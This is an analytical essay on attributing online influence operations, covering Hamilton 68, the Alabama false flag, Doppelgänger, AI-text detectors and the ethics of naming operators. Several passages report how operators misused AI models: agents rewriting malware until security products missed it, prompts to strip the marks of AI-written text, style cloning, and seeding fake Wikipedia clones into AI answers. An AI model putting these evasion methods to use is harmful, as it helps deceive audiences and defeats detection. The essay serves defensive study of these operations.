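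The alliance replied in its *Fact Sheet Hamilton 68 Dashboard* that it had never called all the accounts Russian bots and had repeatedly corrected reporters who did. It said that its method would naturally pick up some genuine Americans, and that some of the supposedly ordinary people on the list had contributed to RT. It also pointed to data Twitter later released, showing that accounts Twitter linked to foreign operations had mentioned #releasethememo, a hashtag the dashboard had highlighted, more than 5,000 times. But the alliance estimated at the time that Russian-linked accounts probably produced a "very, very small percentage" of the hashtag's traffic.

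The alliance did publish these warnings in 2017, as it says, but its account of how carefully it checked the list is less convincing. The original methodology says that researchers "manually reviewed the final list", while the fact sheet says that the team "did not individually review or verify all accounts". Both could be true if the review was a quick search for obvious mistakes, but most readers in 2017 would have assumed it was more thorough.

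Hamilton 68's main flaw was that its dashboard counted only the listed accounts. A hashtag used by a million Americans and a few hundred of those accounts could top the dashboard, even though the listed accounts had contributed almost nothing. Matt Taibbi, the journalist who published the Twitter messages, suggests in Racket News' *Responding to Hamilton 68* that the project was "one of the great media frauds of all time". The evidence supports a lesser charge, because the project included warnings that a fraudster would have left out.

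News outlets then repeated the error. According to The Twitter Files, Twitter communications executive Emily Horne advised scepticism about Hamilton 68, "which as far as I can tell is the only source for these stories". A reader who saw several outlets blame Russia for a hashtag might have thought several newsrooms had investigated it.

The alliance closed the dashboard in December 2018. Its replacement tracks only the accounts of officials and state media, whose ownership anyone can check.

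### Russian-looking followers in Alabama

Before the December 2017 special election for a US Senate seat in Alabama, thousands of Russian-looking Twitter accounts suddenly began following the Republican candidate, Roy Moore. The New York Post and other outlets reported it. A year later, The New York Times obtained an internal report from a secret project to help Moore's Democratic opponent, Doug Jones. The report claimed that the project had orchestrated "an elaborate 'false flag' operation" to make people believe that a Russian botnet, a network of automated accounts, was supporting Moore.

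Jones won narrowly, and there is no evidence that he knew about the project. The Times article is one of three that Jones (2019) attached to a complaint asking the Federal Election Commission to investigate. Part of the story is well established. New Knowledge, a cybersecurity firm, created a Facebook page called Alabama Conservative Politics and acknowledged spending $10,536 on Facebook adverts. Its chief executive told The Washington Post that he had set up a page under false pretences to see whether he could appeal to conservative voters.

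The botnet is harder to attribute. The internal report doesn't state whether the project bought Moore's new followers. New Knowledge's chief executive told the Times that the ruse "does not ring a bell" and that other people had written the report. According to the FEC's *First General Counsel's Report*, the firm claimed never to have seen the internal report and denied using Twitter in its Alabama work. Yet its chief executive had told the Post about buying a few retweets for less than $10.

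The FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2022) explains that the commission dismissed the case because the alleged conduct, even if it happened, didn't appear to break election law. The commission therefore never had to decide who controlled the followers. The internal report makes Russian involvement much less likely, but it isn't conclusive, because people who want to impress a funder may take credit for something they merely noticed.

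The evidence about another project, "Dry Alabama", is firmer because one of the people who worked on it described it openly to the Times. Progressive activists, hoping to put moderate Republicans off Moore, posed as Baptist supporters of his who wanted to ban alcohol. Anyone who attributed the posts by their politics would have wrongly blamed Moore's side.

The Russian-looking followers were weak evidence about who ran the account, because anyone can follow a public account and its owner has little control over who does. At most, they were evidence about whoever controlled the follower accounts. Investigators can guard against this mistake by asking how easily someone else could have produced a clue and who would benefit if people believed it.

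New Knowledge had also written a major report on Russian interference for the Senate Intelligence Committee, and its chief executive had helped build Hamilton 68. People who study influence operations know which traces other investigators look for, so they are well placed to fake them.

### Money, sympathy and shared software

The money for the Alabama project came from the billionaire co-founder of LinkedIn, who funded American Engagement Technologies, which hired New Knowledge. The donor later apologised, claiming to have been unaware of the project and to disapprove of its methods. If that is true, the donor didn't choose the tactics, and it would be misleading to call the donor the sponsor of a false-flag operation without explaining this.

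Dry Alabama had the same $100,000 budget, and the money for both projects passed through the same investment group. But the Times reported that two donors in Virginia had funded Dry Alabama, and New Knowledge denied any part in it. An investigator who had seen only the shared payment channel might have mistaken two projects with different donors and staff for one.

Wording can also blur the distinction between a contractor and a sponsor. Pamment and Smith searched a database of platform takedowns and got 520 results, about two-thirds of which clearly blamed someone. When the culprit was close to a government or party, platforms sometimes used phrases like "individuals associated with" or "employees of". Readers can easily assume that an employee was following orders, but the employee may have acted alone.

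Content that favours a party or government is even weaker evidence that it is behind a campaign, because a sincere supporter acting alone could write the same posts. Anthropic found no proof that the Awami League had directed or funded the Bangladeshi user who wrote fake news in its favour. Some of the stories also suited India's interests, but Anthropic found no sign of state involvement.

Copied material can mislead in a similar way. Anthropic traced a fake news site, "Malaysia Pulse", to the Istanbul company that ran fake accounts in Malaysia, a business that sold political influence. The site republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets with the original source removed. An investigator who traced the articles back to those outlets might have concluded that Moscow or Beijing ran the site.

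Investigators can mistakenly link separate operators who bought or downloaded the same software. Anthropic found no connection between two hacking groups that both used publicly available agent frameworks such as PentAGI. The Russian Doppelgänger campaign used Keitaro, a program that controls which visitors see which page. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) notes that Keitaro is also popular in ordinary online marketing. Finding it on two websites is therefore weak evidence that they share an owner, though an unusual configuration might be better evidence.

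### Doppelgänger and the suspicions that held up

In the summer of 2022, German journalists found invented stories about Ukraine on copies of real news sites. *Doppelganger* (Alaphilippe, Machado and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 50 web addresses that imitated 17 outlets, including Bild and The Guardian. Some of the fake articles opened only for visitors in Germany, while people elsewhere saw "Old Sultan", a fairy tale by the Brothers Grimm.

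Several clues pointed to Russia. Some of the web addresses came from a Russian registrar, and the fake videos were made on computers with Russian settings. The French text read like a bad translation from Russian, and the stories matched Russian propaganda. But someone trying to frame Russia could have arranged all of this. Alaphilippe and colleagues suspected people based in Russia but declined to name an operator, and wrote that they couldn't entirely exclude a false flag.

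Meta published its own findings the same day in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From China and Russia* (Nimmo and Agranovich, 2022), which stated that the network originated in Russia. In December, Meta added that it had linked the network to two Russian companies, Structura National Technologies and the Social Design Agency. Meta's investigation had started from the German journalists' work, so it wasn't wholly independent, but Meta also had private account records.

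Much stronger evidence appeared two years later, in September 2024, when the US Justice Department seized 32 of the campaign's domains. An FBI affidavit alleged that the same two companies, together with ANO Dialog, had worked under the direction and control of Russia's Presidential Administration, and it described the operators' own meeting notes and project proposals. Prosecutors haven't had to prove these allegations at trial, but internal planning documents are a very different kind of evidence from Meta's account records.

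That same month, Laine and Morozova (2024) reported on documents leaked from the Social Design Agency. Leaks can contain forgeries, so it helped that researchers had already collected more than 8,000 of the campaign's adverts. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) combined these adverts with 480 leaked screenshots of Facebook's advertising tool. A forger could have copied the public adverts, but the screenshots showed the advertiser's side of the system.

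The Psychological Defence Research Institute's *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (2025) also used leaked documents, in this case to assess the agency's capabilities. Studies like these can examine different questions, but they don't each count as new confirmation of who ran the campaign.

The early attributions to Russia and to the two companies have therefore held up well. The chain of command is less clear, and DomainTools still described it as not fully transparent in May 2026. Another leak, reported by VSquare, connects the Social Design Agency and the Presidential Administration to a provocation in France. A Serbian court had convicted three men over it and found that Russian intelligence had directed them. Both accounts could be true, since several Russian bodies may have worked together, but attributing the provocation to Russia doesn't establish which of them gave the orders.

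### Why there is no error rate

No one has published a general error rate for attributions, and one can't be calculated from these cases. They are well known because something unusual happened, such as a leak or an admission to a newspaper. The error rate may be higher or lower for attributions that nobody could check later.

The bias can make attributions look either more or less accurate than they are. Journalists like to report embarrassing mistakes, which would make attributions look less accurate. But leaks may come disproportionately from companies already under suspicion, which would make attributions look more accurate. If investigators blame the wrong company and nothing leaks from the real operator, the mistake doesn't come to light.

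It is also unclear how to count successes and failures. The attribution of Doppelgänger could be one success or several, since it involved separate claims about the country, the companies and the government sponsor. Hamilton 68 could be one failure or 600 judgements of varying quality. Alaphilippe and colleagues didn't name an operator, and it would be odd to count their caution as either a success or a failure.

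A proper study of attribution accuracy would take a random sample of old attributions, split each into its claims and check whether each claim was true. The last step is usually impossible. Suppose the truth emerged for 20 of the 520 takedowns in the database, and the platforms had been right about 18. That 90% success rate would be very weak evidence about the other 500.

### Clues that AI has weakened

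Nimmo and Agranovich treated Doppelgänger's use of many languages as a sign of investment. This was sensible in 2022, because the campaign worked mainly in seven languages and someone had to write or translate the articles. By 2025, the French agency that Anthropic investigated was publishing in about 20 languages with a single Claude account.

Fluent translation also removes mistakes like Doppelgänger's clumsy French. Operators still make some mistakes that help with attribution, such as the stray Russian word on the Burke Institute's website. But clean prose is no longer much evidence that a native speaker wrote it. Mistakes are also easier to plant, since anyone can ask a model to write English with a Russian speaker's typical errors.

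Skill is also a much weaker clue to an attacker's identity than it used to be. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a lone, politically motivated hacker who got inside at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations and built a platform for searching the stolen personal data. Anthropic found that a criminal group and a Russian espionage operation used similar methods, and concluded that states now differ from other attackers mainly in intent.

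Intent is harder to observe than skill because investigators have to infer it from the choice of targets, and an operator can add a few decoy targets. The Russian hackers mostly attacked Ukrainian and European government and defence targets. This is better evidence for the attribution than the quality of their tools, but other groups might want the same information.

Those hackers also had AI agents check whether security products detected their malware. When a product did, the agents rewrote the malware and tested it again until none did. Investigators often connect two attacks by finding the same code in both, and rewriting the code makes that harder.

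AI has also made it easy to copy another group's style. Before language models, doing this well required a writer who knew the language and had studied the group's posts. The Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic routinely exported posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels so that Claude could analyse and imitate their voice. Users aligned with the People's Mojahedin cloned a real activist's account and used the clone to talk to his contacts inside Iran. Both apparently wanted to reach an audience, but someone could use the same technique to imitate a rival's propaganda and get the rival blamed.

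Resemblance in style should now count for less as evidence. Access to a group's private server or advertising account is still hard to fake, and so is a payment from its bank account.

### Why "written by AI" reveals so little

Some detectors of AI-written text measure how predictable each word is, because language models tend to choose likelier words than people do. Others are trained on examples of human and AI writing. Both kinds can work well on text similar to what they were tested on, but they can wrongly flag human writing as AI-written when its language is simple or conventional.

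AI-text detectors often mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for AI output. This is a serious problem for investigators, because many honest users post in a second language. *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang et al., Stanford University, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers and found that, on average, they wrongly flagged more than half. The same year, OpenAI withdrew its own detector for low accuracy. In OpenAI's tests, it had caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text.

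Those results are old, and newer detectors can do much better under favourable conditions, as with Antonakaki and Ioannidis's simulated Telegram posts. But operators can evade detection by fine-tuning a private model or just editing the output. Anthropic found operators asking Claude to remove the usual marks of automated text. Short posts also contain little text for a detector to analyse, and a post that a person wrote and a model translated may have no correct label.

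Even a perfect detector would be of limited help. Suppose AI writes 80% of the posts from fake accounts and 40% of the posts from genuine ones. The likelihood ratio for an AI-written post would be

$$\frac{P(\text{AI-written}\mid\text{fake})}{P(\text{AI-written}\mid\text{genuine})}=\frac{0.8}{0.4}=2$$

If fake accounts were twice as likely as real ones to post AI-written text, learning that AI wrote a post would only double the odds that the account was fake. That ratio will fall towards 1 as more honest people use AI. And if Russian and Iranian operators use AI equally often, an AI-text detector can't help distinguish between them.

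AI text is much better evidence when investigators can tie it to a particular user, as OpenAI did by matching published articles to its logs.

### The operator's own numbers

The Istanbul company marketed its Malaysian election platform as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". The platform covered all 222 parliamentary constituencies and combined census and electoral data with millions of voter records.

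It would be a mistake to report that the campaign reached millions of people based on the unverified figures on the platform's dashboard. The company was selling the service, so it had a reason to show large numbers, and a journalist who repeated them would have been advertising for the company. Even an exact count would have included likes and views generated by the company's own fake accounts. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale because it had spread across several platforms without evidence of reaching authentic communities.

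The dashboards can also mislead people about the sponsor. Anthropic saw a request for a million artificial views on the Malaysian prime minister's account. The request shows who was supposed to benefit, but it could have come from a supporter or been part of a sales demonstration. The company had sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, and Anthropic found no evidence that it got one.

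The Social Design Agency advertised itself in much the same way. In a leaked video edited like a film trailer, it boasted of "300 media outlets, 20 think tanks". Outside estimates of Doppelgänger's reach vary widely because they measure different things. DomainTools estimated, largely from the subscriber counts of big Telegram channels, that a typical wave of stories reached 1.5 to 2.7 million users. CheckFirst estimated that the agency's adverts in the EU received about 123,000 clicks after the EU sanctioned it in July 2023. Clicks are a more cautious guide to how many people paid attention, because many subscribers never open a given post, but bots can click too.

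### Safeguards

Outside review would have helped most with Hamilton 68. The alliance had good reasons to keep the list private, since publishing it would have exposed real people and prompted others to change their behaviour. But it could have let a few independent researchers examine 50 randomly chosen accounts in confidence. If only 12 of the 600 accounts were wrong, a sample of 50 would contain one mistake on average, so finding 20 would have shown that the error rate was far higher. The alliance would first have had to define what counted as a mistake, which might have exposed the difference between "relevant" and "Russian" accounts.

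Reviewers are most useful if they don't know which culprit the investigators suspect. They should also be free to disagree in public. Smith and colleagues describe criticism as normal in a field without agreed standards. In a 2020 survey, a third of respondents called the lack of shared standards an important concern.

Keeping a written record of rejected explanations, such as a table of competing hypotheses, protects against several of the other mistakes. If a campaign favours a political party, the record should list the party, a sincere supporter, and a rival trying to embarrass the party as possible sources. If a contractor ran the campaign, the record should have a separate entry for evidence about its client, left blank if there is none.

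One essay in Smith and colleagues' collection warns researchers against assuming that only adversaries run influence operations. In Alabama, an investigator who considered only Russia and Moore's own supporters could not have identified who was responsible.

Published data lets other people test connections that the first investigators may have overrated. Meta released the domains, petitions and Telegram channels it had linked to Doppelgänger, so outsiders could look for the same traits on unrelated sites. If thousands of ordinary marketing sites use the same software, for example, the connection is weak. When investigators can't publish data for privacy reasons, they can at least describe the trait and estimate how common it is.

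Anyone who repeats an attribution should name its original source and say what, if anything, they checked themselves. Pamment and Smith mention a Graphika report that did this well. Graphika repeated a platform's attribution to Russian military intelligence but told readers that it didn't have enough evidence to verify the claim.

Corrections also need to reach the people who saw the mistake. The alliance published several clarifications about Hamilton 68, but reporters kept misusing the data. They would have been less likely to miss a warning, placed beside every chart, that some of the accounts belonged to real Americans. When an attribution turns out to be wrong, its publisher should put the correction at the top of the original page, change the headline if necessary and tell the outlets that repeated the claim.

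## When to publish and whom to name

Naming a person needs a stronger justification than exposing a network, because a mistake can do more harm. An investigator who wrongly links two websites can correct the page, often before the mistake does much harm. But someone wrongly named as a propagandist or a seller of deepfakes may get threats within hours and may still find the accusation in search results years later.

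### The Boston misidentification

The standard warning about naming the wrong person comes from the Boston Marathon bombing of 15 April 2013, which killed three people. Three days later, the FBI published pictures of two suspects and asked the public for help. Reddit users had already been searching photographs of the crowd. Some thought one suspect looked like Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old Brown University student who had been missing for a month.

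That night a Twitter user claimed that Boston police had named Tripathi over their radio. The Atlantic later checked recordings of the radio traffic and found no mention of him. But journalists had already repeated the claim, and many people thought it confirmed that Reddit had been right. Tripathi's family, who had set up a Facebook page to help find him, got a lot of abuse and many calls from reporters. By morning the police had identified the suspects as two brothers with no connection to him. Tripathi was already dead, and a rowing team found his body in a river in Providence the following week.

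The evidence against Tripathi was his resemblance to a poor photograph, which thousands of other young men might have resembled too. He stood out because he was missing, for reasons unrelated to the bombing. The supposed police announcement wasn't independent evidence, since people were already listening for his name. Smith and colleagues cite the case as an early example of the harm that poor open-source work can do.

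Crowds make this mistake easily because nobody in them is responsible for the final decision. Each person adds a photo or repeats a post, and no editor has to phone the family before the name appears. Crowds can still help with less dangerous tasks. Europol, for example, asks the public to identify objects from the background of child-abuse images, such as a shopping bag or a curtain pattern, and keeps the people out of the pictures it publishes.

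### Three kinds of doxxing

Doxxing means publishing a person's identity or private details without consent. *Doxing*, a philosophical analysis (Douglas, 2016), distinguishes three kinds by what the person loses.

| Kind | What the publisher reveals | What the person loses | When it can be justified, according to Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deanonymising | Who is behind a pseudonym | Anonymity | When the public has an interest in knowing |
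| Targeting | Where someone can be physically found | Obscurity | Never, because it raises the risk of physical harm |
| Delegitimising | Private information that damages a reputation | Credibility | When it is evidence of real wrongdoing that concerns the public |

Once strangers know a person's name, they can usually find an address. If they also learn something damaging about that person, they have both a motive for harassment and the means to carry it out.

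Douglas puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to publish. The information must affect the public's welfare, which is a stricter test than public curiosity, and the publisher may reveal only enough to establish the wrongdoing. Douglas also holds that publishing to humiliate or intimidate someone is always wrong.

Two of Douglas's cases show how hard these conditions are to meet. In 2014 Newsweek named a man as the creator of Bitcoin, which he has consistently denied. Douglas sees little public benefit in naming Bitcoin's creator, even correctly, because anyone can inspect its design and code. In the other case, the blog Gawker named a Reddit moderator who ran forums for voyeuristic pictures of women and sexualised pictures of girls, and he lost his job. Douglas thinks stopping hate speech might justify naming him, but points out that Reddit could have removed the forums instead.

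Douglas also distinguishes ordinary pen names, which needn't deceive anyone, from literary hoaxes, in which an author invents a life story to gain credibility. Sockpuppets are closer to hoaxes. The paid account that defended Nvidia's chip sales was more persuasive because it posed as a nurse's aide. Readers therefore have an interest in learning that the persona was fake, which they can do without learning who typed the posts.

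In *Doxing as Audience Vigilantism against Hate Speech* (2020), Douglas defends naming people who spread hate speech if the purpose is to start deradicalising them. This defence depends on what Douglas calls reintegrative shaming, which condemns what people did but leaves them a way back into the community. Reintegrative shaming is hard to apply to hired operators because an employee who posts propaganda for a salary may have no extreme beliefs to give up, and the readers of an exposé cannot welcome anyone back.

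### How naming an operator compares

Douglas's definition of doxxing covers careful journalism as well as revenge, so it includes a newspaper revealing an operator's name. Unlike harassers, good investigators choose people for what they did, check the evidence, ask for a reply and leave out home addresses. They also sign their work, so the person they name knows whom to complain to or sue.

These are real moral differences, but the named person may not notice them. An angry reader can find the address the newspaper left out. Publishers are therefore partly responsible for harassment they could have foreseen, even if they never wanted it.

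This definition of doxxing concerns individuals, so naming a company doesn't meet it. But naming a company can effectively name its directors, because many public registers list them. If a company has one owner and two employees, anyone who reads its name can identify the owner in a few minutes.

### Three policies on names

The best argument for naming the individuals responsible is that they outlast their companies, domains and accounts. DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026) traces that Russian network's continuous operation from 2022 to 2026, despite repeated exposure of the Social Design Agency. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia creates fake Wikipedia-style sites to influence AI and users* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Bloomberg obtained internal documents of the agency, which was by then under sanctions. The documents described a plan to use fake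 websites and Wikipedia clones to get Russian propaganda into AI systems' answers. If such a firm closed and its managers opened another, a bank or client could recognise them only by their names.

How much naming someone achieves depends on where they live. In September 2024 the US Treasury announced sanctions on ten people and two organisations over Russian influence operations, and SecurityWeek noted that two of the people were still at large. Publicity may do little harm to someone who works for the Russian state in Moscow, but it could do a great deal to a person with customers and a mortgage in Western Europe.

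Supporters of naming only organisations can point out that the evidence often identifies a company but no individuals. A company is also better able than most people to answer an accusation, pay for a lawyer and survive a mistaken accusation. AI companies take a similar approach to naming. Anthropic named BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, the Istanbul firm it linked to the Malaysian election platform, but none of the firm's staff.

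OpenAI's *Operation "Sponsored Discontent"* (2025) likewise names a Chinese company, Jilin Yousen Culture Communication, that some Latin American news sites had connected with the credited author of Spanish-language articles. It refers to the author only as "an individual". Withholding the name gave the author little privacy because the byline was public, but it avoided accusing a person who might not have written the articles or might not exist.

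Investigators could instead give identities to the authorities and publish only their methods and indicators. Police can demand bank records, courts can test the evidence, and the suspect gets no warning. Microsoft did something similar when it withheld the names of two suspected Storm-2139 members in the United States.

But this policy assumes that the authorities are honest and willing to act. Giving a government the names of a contractor's employees would be dangerous when the evidence suggests that the same government sponsored the campaign. Elsewhere the police may do nothing, which leaves victims of a deepfake site with no name to put in a lawsuit.

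### Four people

The policies give very different results depending on the person's part in the campaign.

| Person | Name individuals | Name organisations only | Tell the authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of an influence company | Readers learn who made the decisions | The owner may be one search away | Works if the authorities are independent of the client |
| Junior employee | Someone with little control takes the blame | The employee keeps their privacy | Police may treat a captive worker as a criminal |
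| Unwitting local researcher | An innocent person looks like a foreign agent | Colleagues and neighbours may still make the connection | The researcher may be a useful witness |
| Anonymous owner of a deepfake site | Victims learn whom to sue | There may be no organisation to name | Works if police have the time and jurisdiction |

There is a good case for naming the company's owner if records show that this person actually controls it. A register entry isn't enough, because the owner on paper may be a stand-in. Emails showing who gave instructions, or bank records showing who received the profits, would be much better evidence.

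A junior employee should normally stay anonymous. Some did the work under threat, as in the scam compounds, and others could be quickly replaced. This doesn't apply to an employee who personally threatened a victim, since a low rank doesn't excuse that.

The local staff of the fake Social Research Center are an easy case. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI's view that they "conducted research tasks in good faith", and much of what the center published was apparently their original work. A reporter who names the center should say so near the top of the story, because former staff may list the job on their CVs.

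Some of the people a campaign deceives are well known. In 2024, several American influencers said someone had tricked them into making videos for a Tennessee firm, apparently Tenet Media, as part of a campaign that US authorities linked to Russia, SecurityWeek reported. Their audiences had a strong interest in knowing who had paid for the videos. A fair story could name the influencers as paid contributors and report that they denied knowing the source of the money, without calling them operators.

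The case for naming an individual is strongest for the owner of the deepfake site. The harm is serious, there may be no company to hold responsible, and the owner's anonymity allows the business to continue. MrDeepFakes is more complicated because it closed days before the journalists published their findings, so naming the owner was no longer needed to shut it down. Naming the owner could still be justified because it gave the people in the videos someone to hold accountable and made it harder for the owner to start again under another brand.

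### A decision sequence

These arguments lead to seven checks that an editor can make in order. If the case for publishing a name fails any of them, the story can usually run without the name.

1. **Evidence.** Grade the claim about the person separately from the claim about the company. If it is 90% likely that a company ran the campaign, and 80% likely that this person directed it if so, the combined probability is only 72%.
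2. **Role.** Establish what the person decided, knew and gained. Leave out people who only followed instructions or didn't know what they were part of.
3. **Public interest.** Identify the harm to the public that the name would help to prevent or put right.
4. **Necessity.** Ask whether a company name, a job description or a list of domains would do the same work.
5. **Reply.** Put the specific allegations to the person, with enough time to answer. Archive the evidence first, because the request may prompt them to delete it.
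6. **Retaliation.** Consider what strangers, employers, criminals or governments might do to the person, their family and anyone with the same name. Cut details such as addresses and photographs of relatives.
7. **Correction.** Decide before publication who will handle complaints and how a correction will reach people who saw the original.

Evidence and necessity affect each other. Let *p* be the probability that the person is responsible, *B* the extra benefit of printing the name if they are, and *H* the harm of printing it if they aren't. The expected benefit exceeds the expected harm only if

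$$pB>(1-p)H,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{H}{B+H}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that wrongly naming someone does four times as much harm as correctly naming them does good. The editor then needs to be more than 80% sure. If the platform could stop most of the abuse without the name, so that naming does only a fifth as much good, the threshold rises to about 95%. This is why *B* should include only what the name adds, rather than the value of the whole story.

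This should be a minimum standard. Many people would object to ruining an innocent person's life even if a policy of naming people did more good than harm on average. Threatening a guilty person is also wrong, so an editor should subtract from *B* the harm from any likely retaliation against that person or their family.

The necessity check also applies to people and organisations that an operator has fooled. OpenAI found that seven fake journalists, run from Iran, had placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. Not naming the outlets spared small publications some embarrassment, but their readers couldn't tell which articles were propaganda. It would be better to tell the editors privately, give them a week to label the articles, and name any outlet that left them up unchanged.

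Role descriptions need checking again when others repeat them. OpenAI linked the account behind the reports on "cyber special operations" to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. CyberScoop's opening sentence made a stronger claim, calling the user "a Chinese law enforcement official." If OpenAI had published a name, that stronger claim would have been about a named person.

### The Berkeley Protocol and journalists' codes

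The Berkeley Protocol, published in 2020 by the UN human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, is a guide to open-source investigations, mainly of war crimes and human rights abuses. It sets out six stages of work: searching online, making a preliminary assessment of the results, then collecting, preserving, verifying and analysing the material. Investigators should record each step so that a court can see where a file came from and whether anyone changed it.

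The protocol's principles include data minimisation, which means collecting only the personal information that the investigation needs. This extends the decision sequence to what investigators collect, because a database of suspects can leak even if nobody publishes it. An investigator who has looked through breached passwords to identify one administrator has no reason to keep everyone else's. The protocol is less help in deciding whether to print a name, since it focuses mainly on evidence that lawyers and courts can use.

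Journalists' codes deal with publication more directly. In the United States, the Society of Professional Journalists tells reporters to weigh the consequences of publishing personal information and of identifying suspects before they face charges. In Britain, many newspapers follow the Editors' Code of Practice, which requires editors who intrude on someone's privacy to show that they reasonably believed publication would serve the public interest and be proportionate to it. The code also requires them to correct significant inaccuracies promptly and prominently.

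The codes agree with most of the decision sequence but don't require a separate confidence level for each claim.

### Defamation, privacy and suits meant to silence

Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation. In the United States, public officials and public figures who sue must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Private individuals usually have to show only negligence. A junior employee would therefore have an easier case than a famous businessman, which fits the ethical argument for being more careful with employees.

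English law is harder on publishers because they generally have to prove that a damaging statement is true. They have another defence if the statement was on a matter of public interest and they reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest. A record of the explanations they considered and rejected, along with an honest request for comment, can help show that the belief was reasonable.

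English courts also distinguish between stating that someone is guilty, that there are reasonable grounds to suspect them, and that there are grounds to investigate. This gives confidence levels some legal weight, but the court decides what an ordinary reader would understand. Writing "likely" in the ninth paragraph won't offset a headline that calls someone a Russian agent. A newspaper usually can't defend itself by proving that OpenAI made the allegation first, because courts generally treat repeating a defamatory claim as making it.

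True statements can break privacy law. In 2022 the UK Supreme Court ruled against the news agency Bloomberg and held that people under criminal investigation generally have a reasonable expectation of privacy about the investigation until they are charged. An investigator who gives a name to the police therefore can't assume it is safe to report that the police are investigating that person.

European data-protection law gives people rights over information about them, including the right to know who holds it. If these rights applied in full, an operator could ask to see a reporter's file. Article 85 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires member states to make exemptions for journalism and academic expression where needed to protect free speech. The EU's highest court has interpreted journalism broadly enough to include some people who don't work for the media, so volunteer investigators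 may qualify. An AI company's position is less certain because it collected the information while providing a service to the user.

Some people sue mainly to make an investigator spend money. Lawyers call these cases SLAPPs, or strategic lawsuits against public participation. In 2021 Yevgeny Prigozhin, who financed the Internet Research Agency, sued Bellingcat's founder personally, rather than Bellingcat, in London over tweets that linked Prigozhin to the Wagner mercenary group. The case collapsed in 2022 after Prigozhin's lawyers withdrew, reportedly leaving Bellingcat's founder with costs of about £70,000. A few months later, Prigozhin announced that he had founded Wagner.

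The EU adopted a law against SLAPPs in 2024. It lets courts dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early and make the claimant pay, but it covers only civil cases with a cross-border element. Member states had until May 2026 to put it into effect. For a small group, legal insurance and a lawyer's review before publication may matter more than the chance of winning years later.

### Reading and publishing users' chats

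AI companies can't investigate most operators without reading what they typed. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* allows staff to review what automated systems flag. According to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), these reviewers have limited access to user information and work in secure systems. OpenAI tells the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Users can appeal a ban, but neither document offers them a chance to respond before OpenAI publishes a case study about them.

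Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy, available through the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, allows the company to share personal data with the authorities or other third parties if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary for purposes such as preventing serious harm or dealing with illegal activity. It also allows the company to publish "aggregated, de-identified, or anonymized findings" from research. *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, also from Anthropic, says the July changes apply only to consumer accounts, so business customers have different terms.

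OpenAI's policy has a similar good-faith standard. ConductAtlas' *Data Sharing with Law Enforcement and Government Authorities* objects that this lets the company disclose conversations without a court order and that users have no guarantee of being told.

The policies clearly allow staff to read flagged chats, which seems reasonable when the alternative is to let fraud and harassment continue, but they are less clear about publishing extracts. Anthropic's threat report quotes the Bangladeshi user's boast that "no one knows the news is fake" and names the user's district. More than two million people live there, so this doesn't identify anyone. But the same report also gives another user's former job, a senior post at a Russian state outlet's service for one country. Very few people can have held that post, so a reader may be able to find the user's name with one search even though the report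 leaves it out.

Anthropic published the online handles of several suspected hackers, which helps other companies recognise them. But old forum accounts can link a handle to a legal name, and anyone who makes that link carelessly may blame a stranger who once used the same handle.

The chats also contain information about victims. Anthropic described false allegations made on the Malaysian platform against an opposition politician but did not name the politician, which avoided spreading the smear. The same care should apply to dissidents on a target list and to people whose messages an operator pasted into a chatbot.

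OpenAI defended its users' privacy when The New York Times demanded 20 million ChatGPT conversations for its copyright lawsuit, objecting that this would expose millions of chats unrelated to the case. A judge ordered the company to hand them over with identifying details removed. OpenAI can consistently resist a bulk demand and publish extracts from a few banned accounts, but by its own argument, it should publish only the extracts that an attribution needs. These could include a prompt that reveals who commissioned a campaign, but not a user's question about their health.

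### Threats to investigators

Investigators can face physical danger as well as lawsuits. A group of Bulgarians followed Christo Grozev, formerly the head of Bellingcat's work on Russia, around Europe, and their leaders discussed kidnapping or killing him. The group also watched the editor of The Insider. British courts convicted them in 2025 of spying for Russia.

Doxxing is a common form of retaliation. *Doxing* (Molas, 2025) adds evidence that pro-Russian combatants have doxxed supporters of Ukraine, including people abroad. After Microsoft sued Storm-2139, people in the group's chat channels posted personal details of the company's lawyers.

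Douglas argues that people who remove someone's anonymity shouldn't be anonymous themselves, because they should be accountable. But a researcher whose parents live in the sponsor's country may have good reason to stay off the byline. A publisher can solve most of the problem by signing the report as an organisation, taking legal responsibility for it and naming an editor who will answer complaints. It should ask local partners well before publication whether and how they want to be named, since the sponsor may be able to retaliate against them much more easily than against colleagues in London or Washington.

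### What exposure teaches operators

Operators read what investigators publish about them. On 4 September 2024, the US Justice Department released the FBI affidavit on the Social Design Agency and Doppelgänger. A network of 77 X accounts then started posting that Ukraine was behind the campaigns that experts had attributed to Russia, according to Alethea's *Stormkiller*.

Some posts falsely attributed this claim to the experts. A video with Microsoft's branding, posted on 10 September, claimed that Bellingcat's founder had called one of the Russian operations a Ukrainian project. At least 76 reposts appeared in under a minute, and the founder publicly condemned the video as fake. Eight days later, another video falsely credited CheckFirst with a similar finding.

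The network also changed how it spread its posts. It had mostly relied on established accounts that replied to news outlets, but now at least 420 accounts, created in batches, reposted the same material simultaneously. The new method was easier to detect, and X suspended most of the accounts. The operators also attacked the attribution, which they may have learned to do from the affidavit, but they did not conceal their own activity any better.

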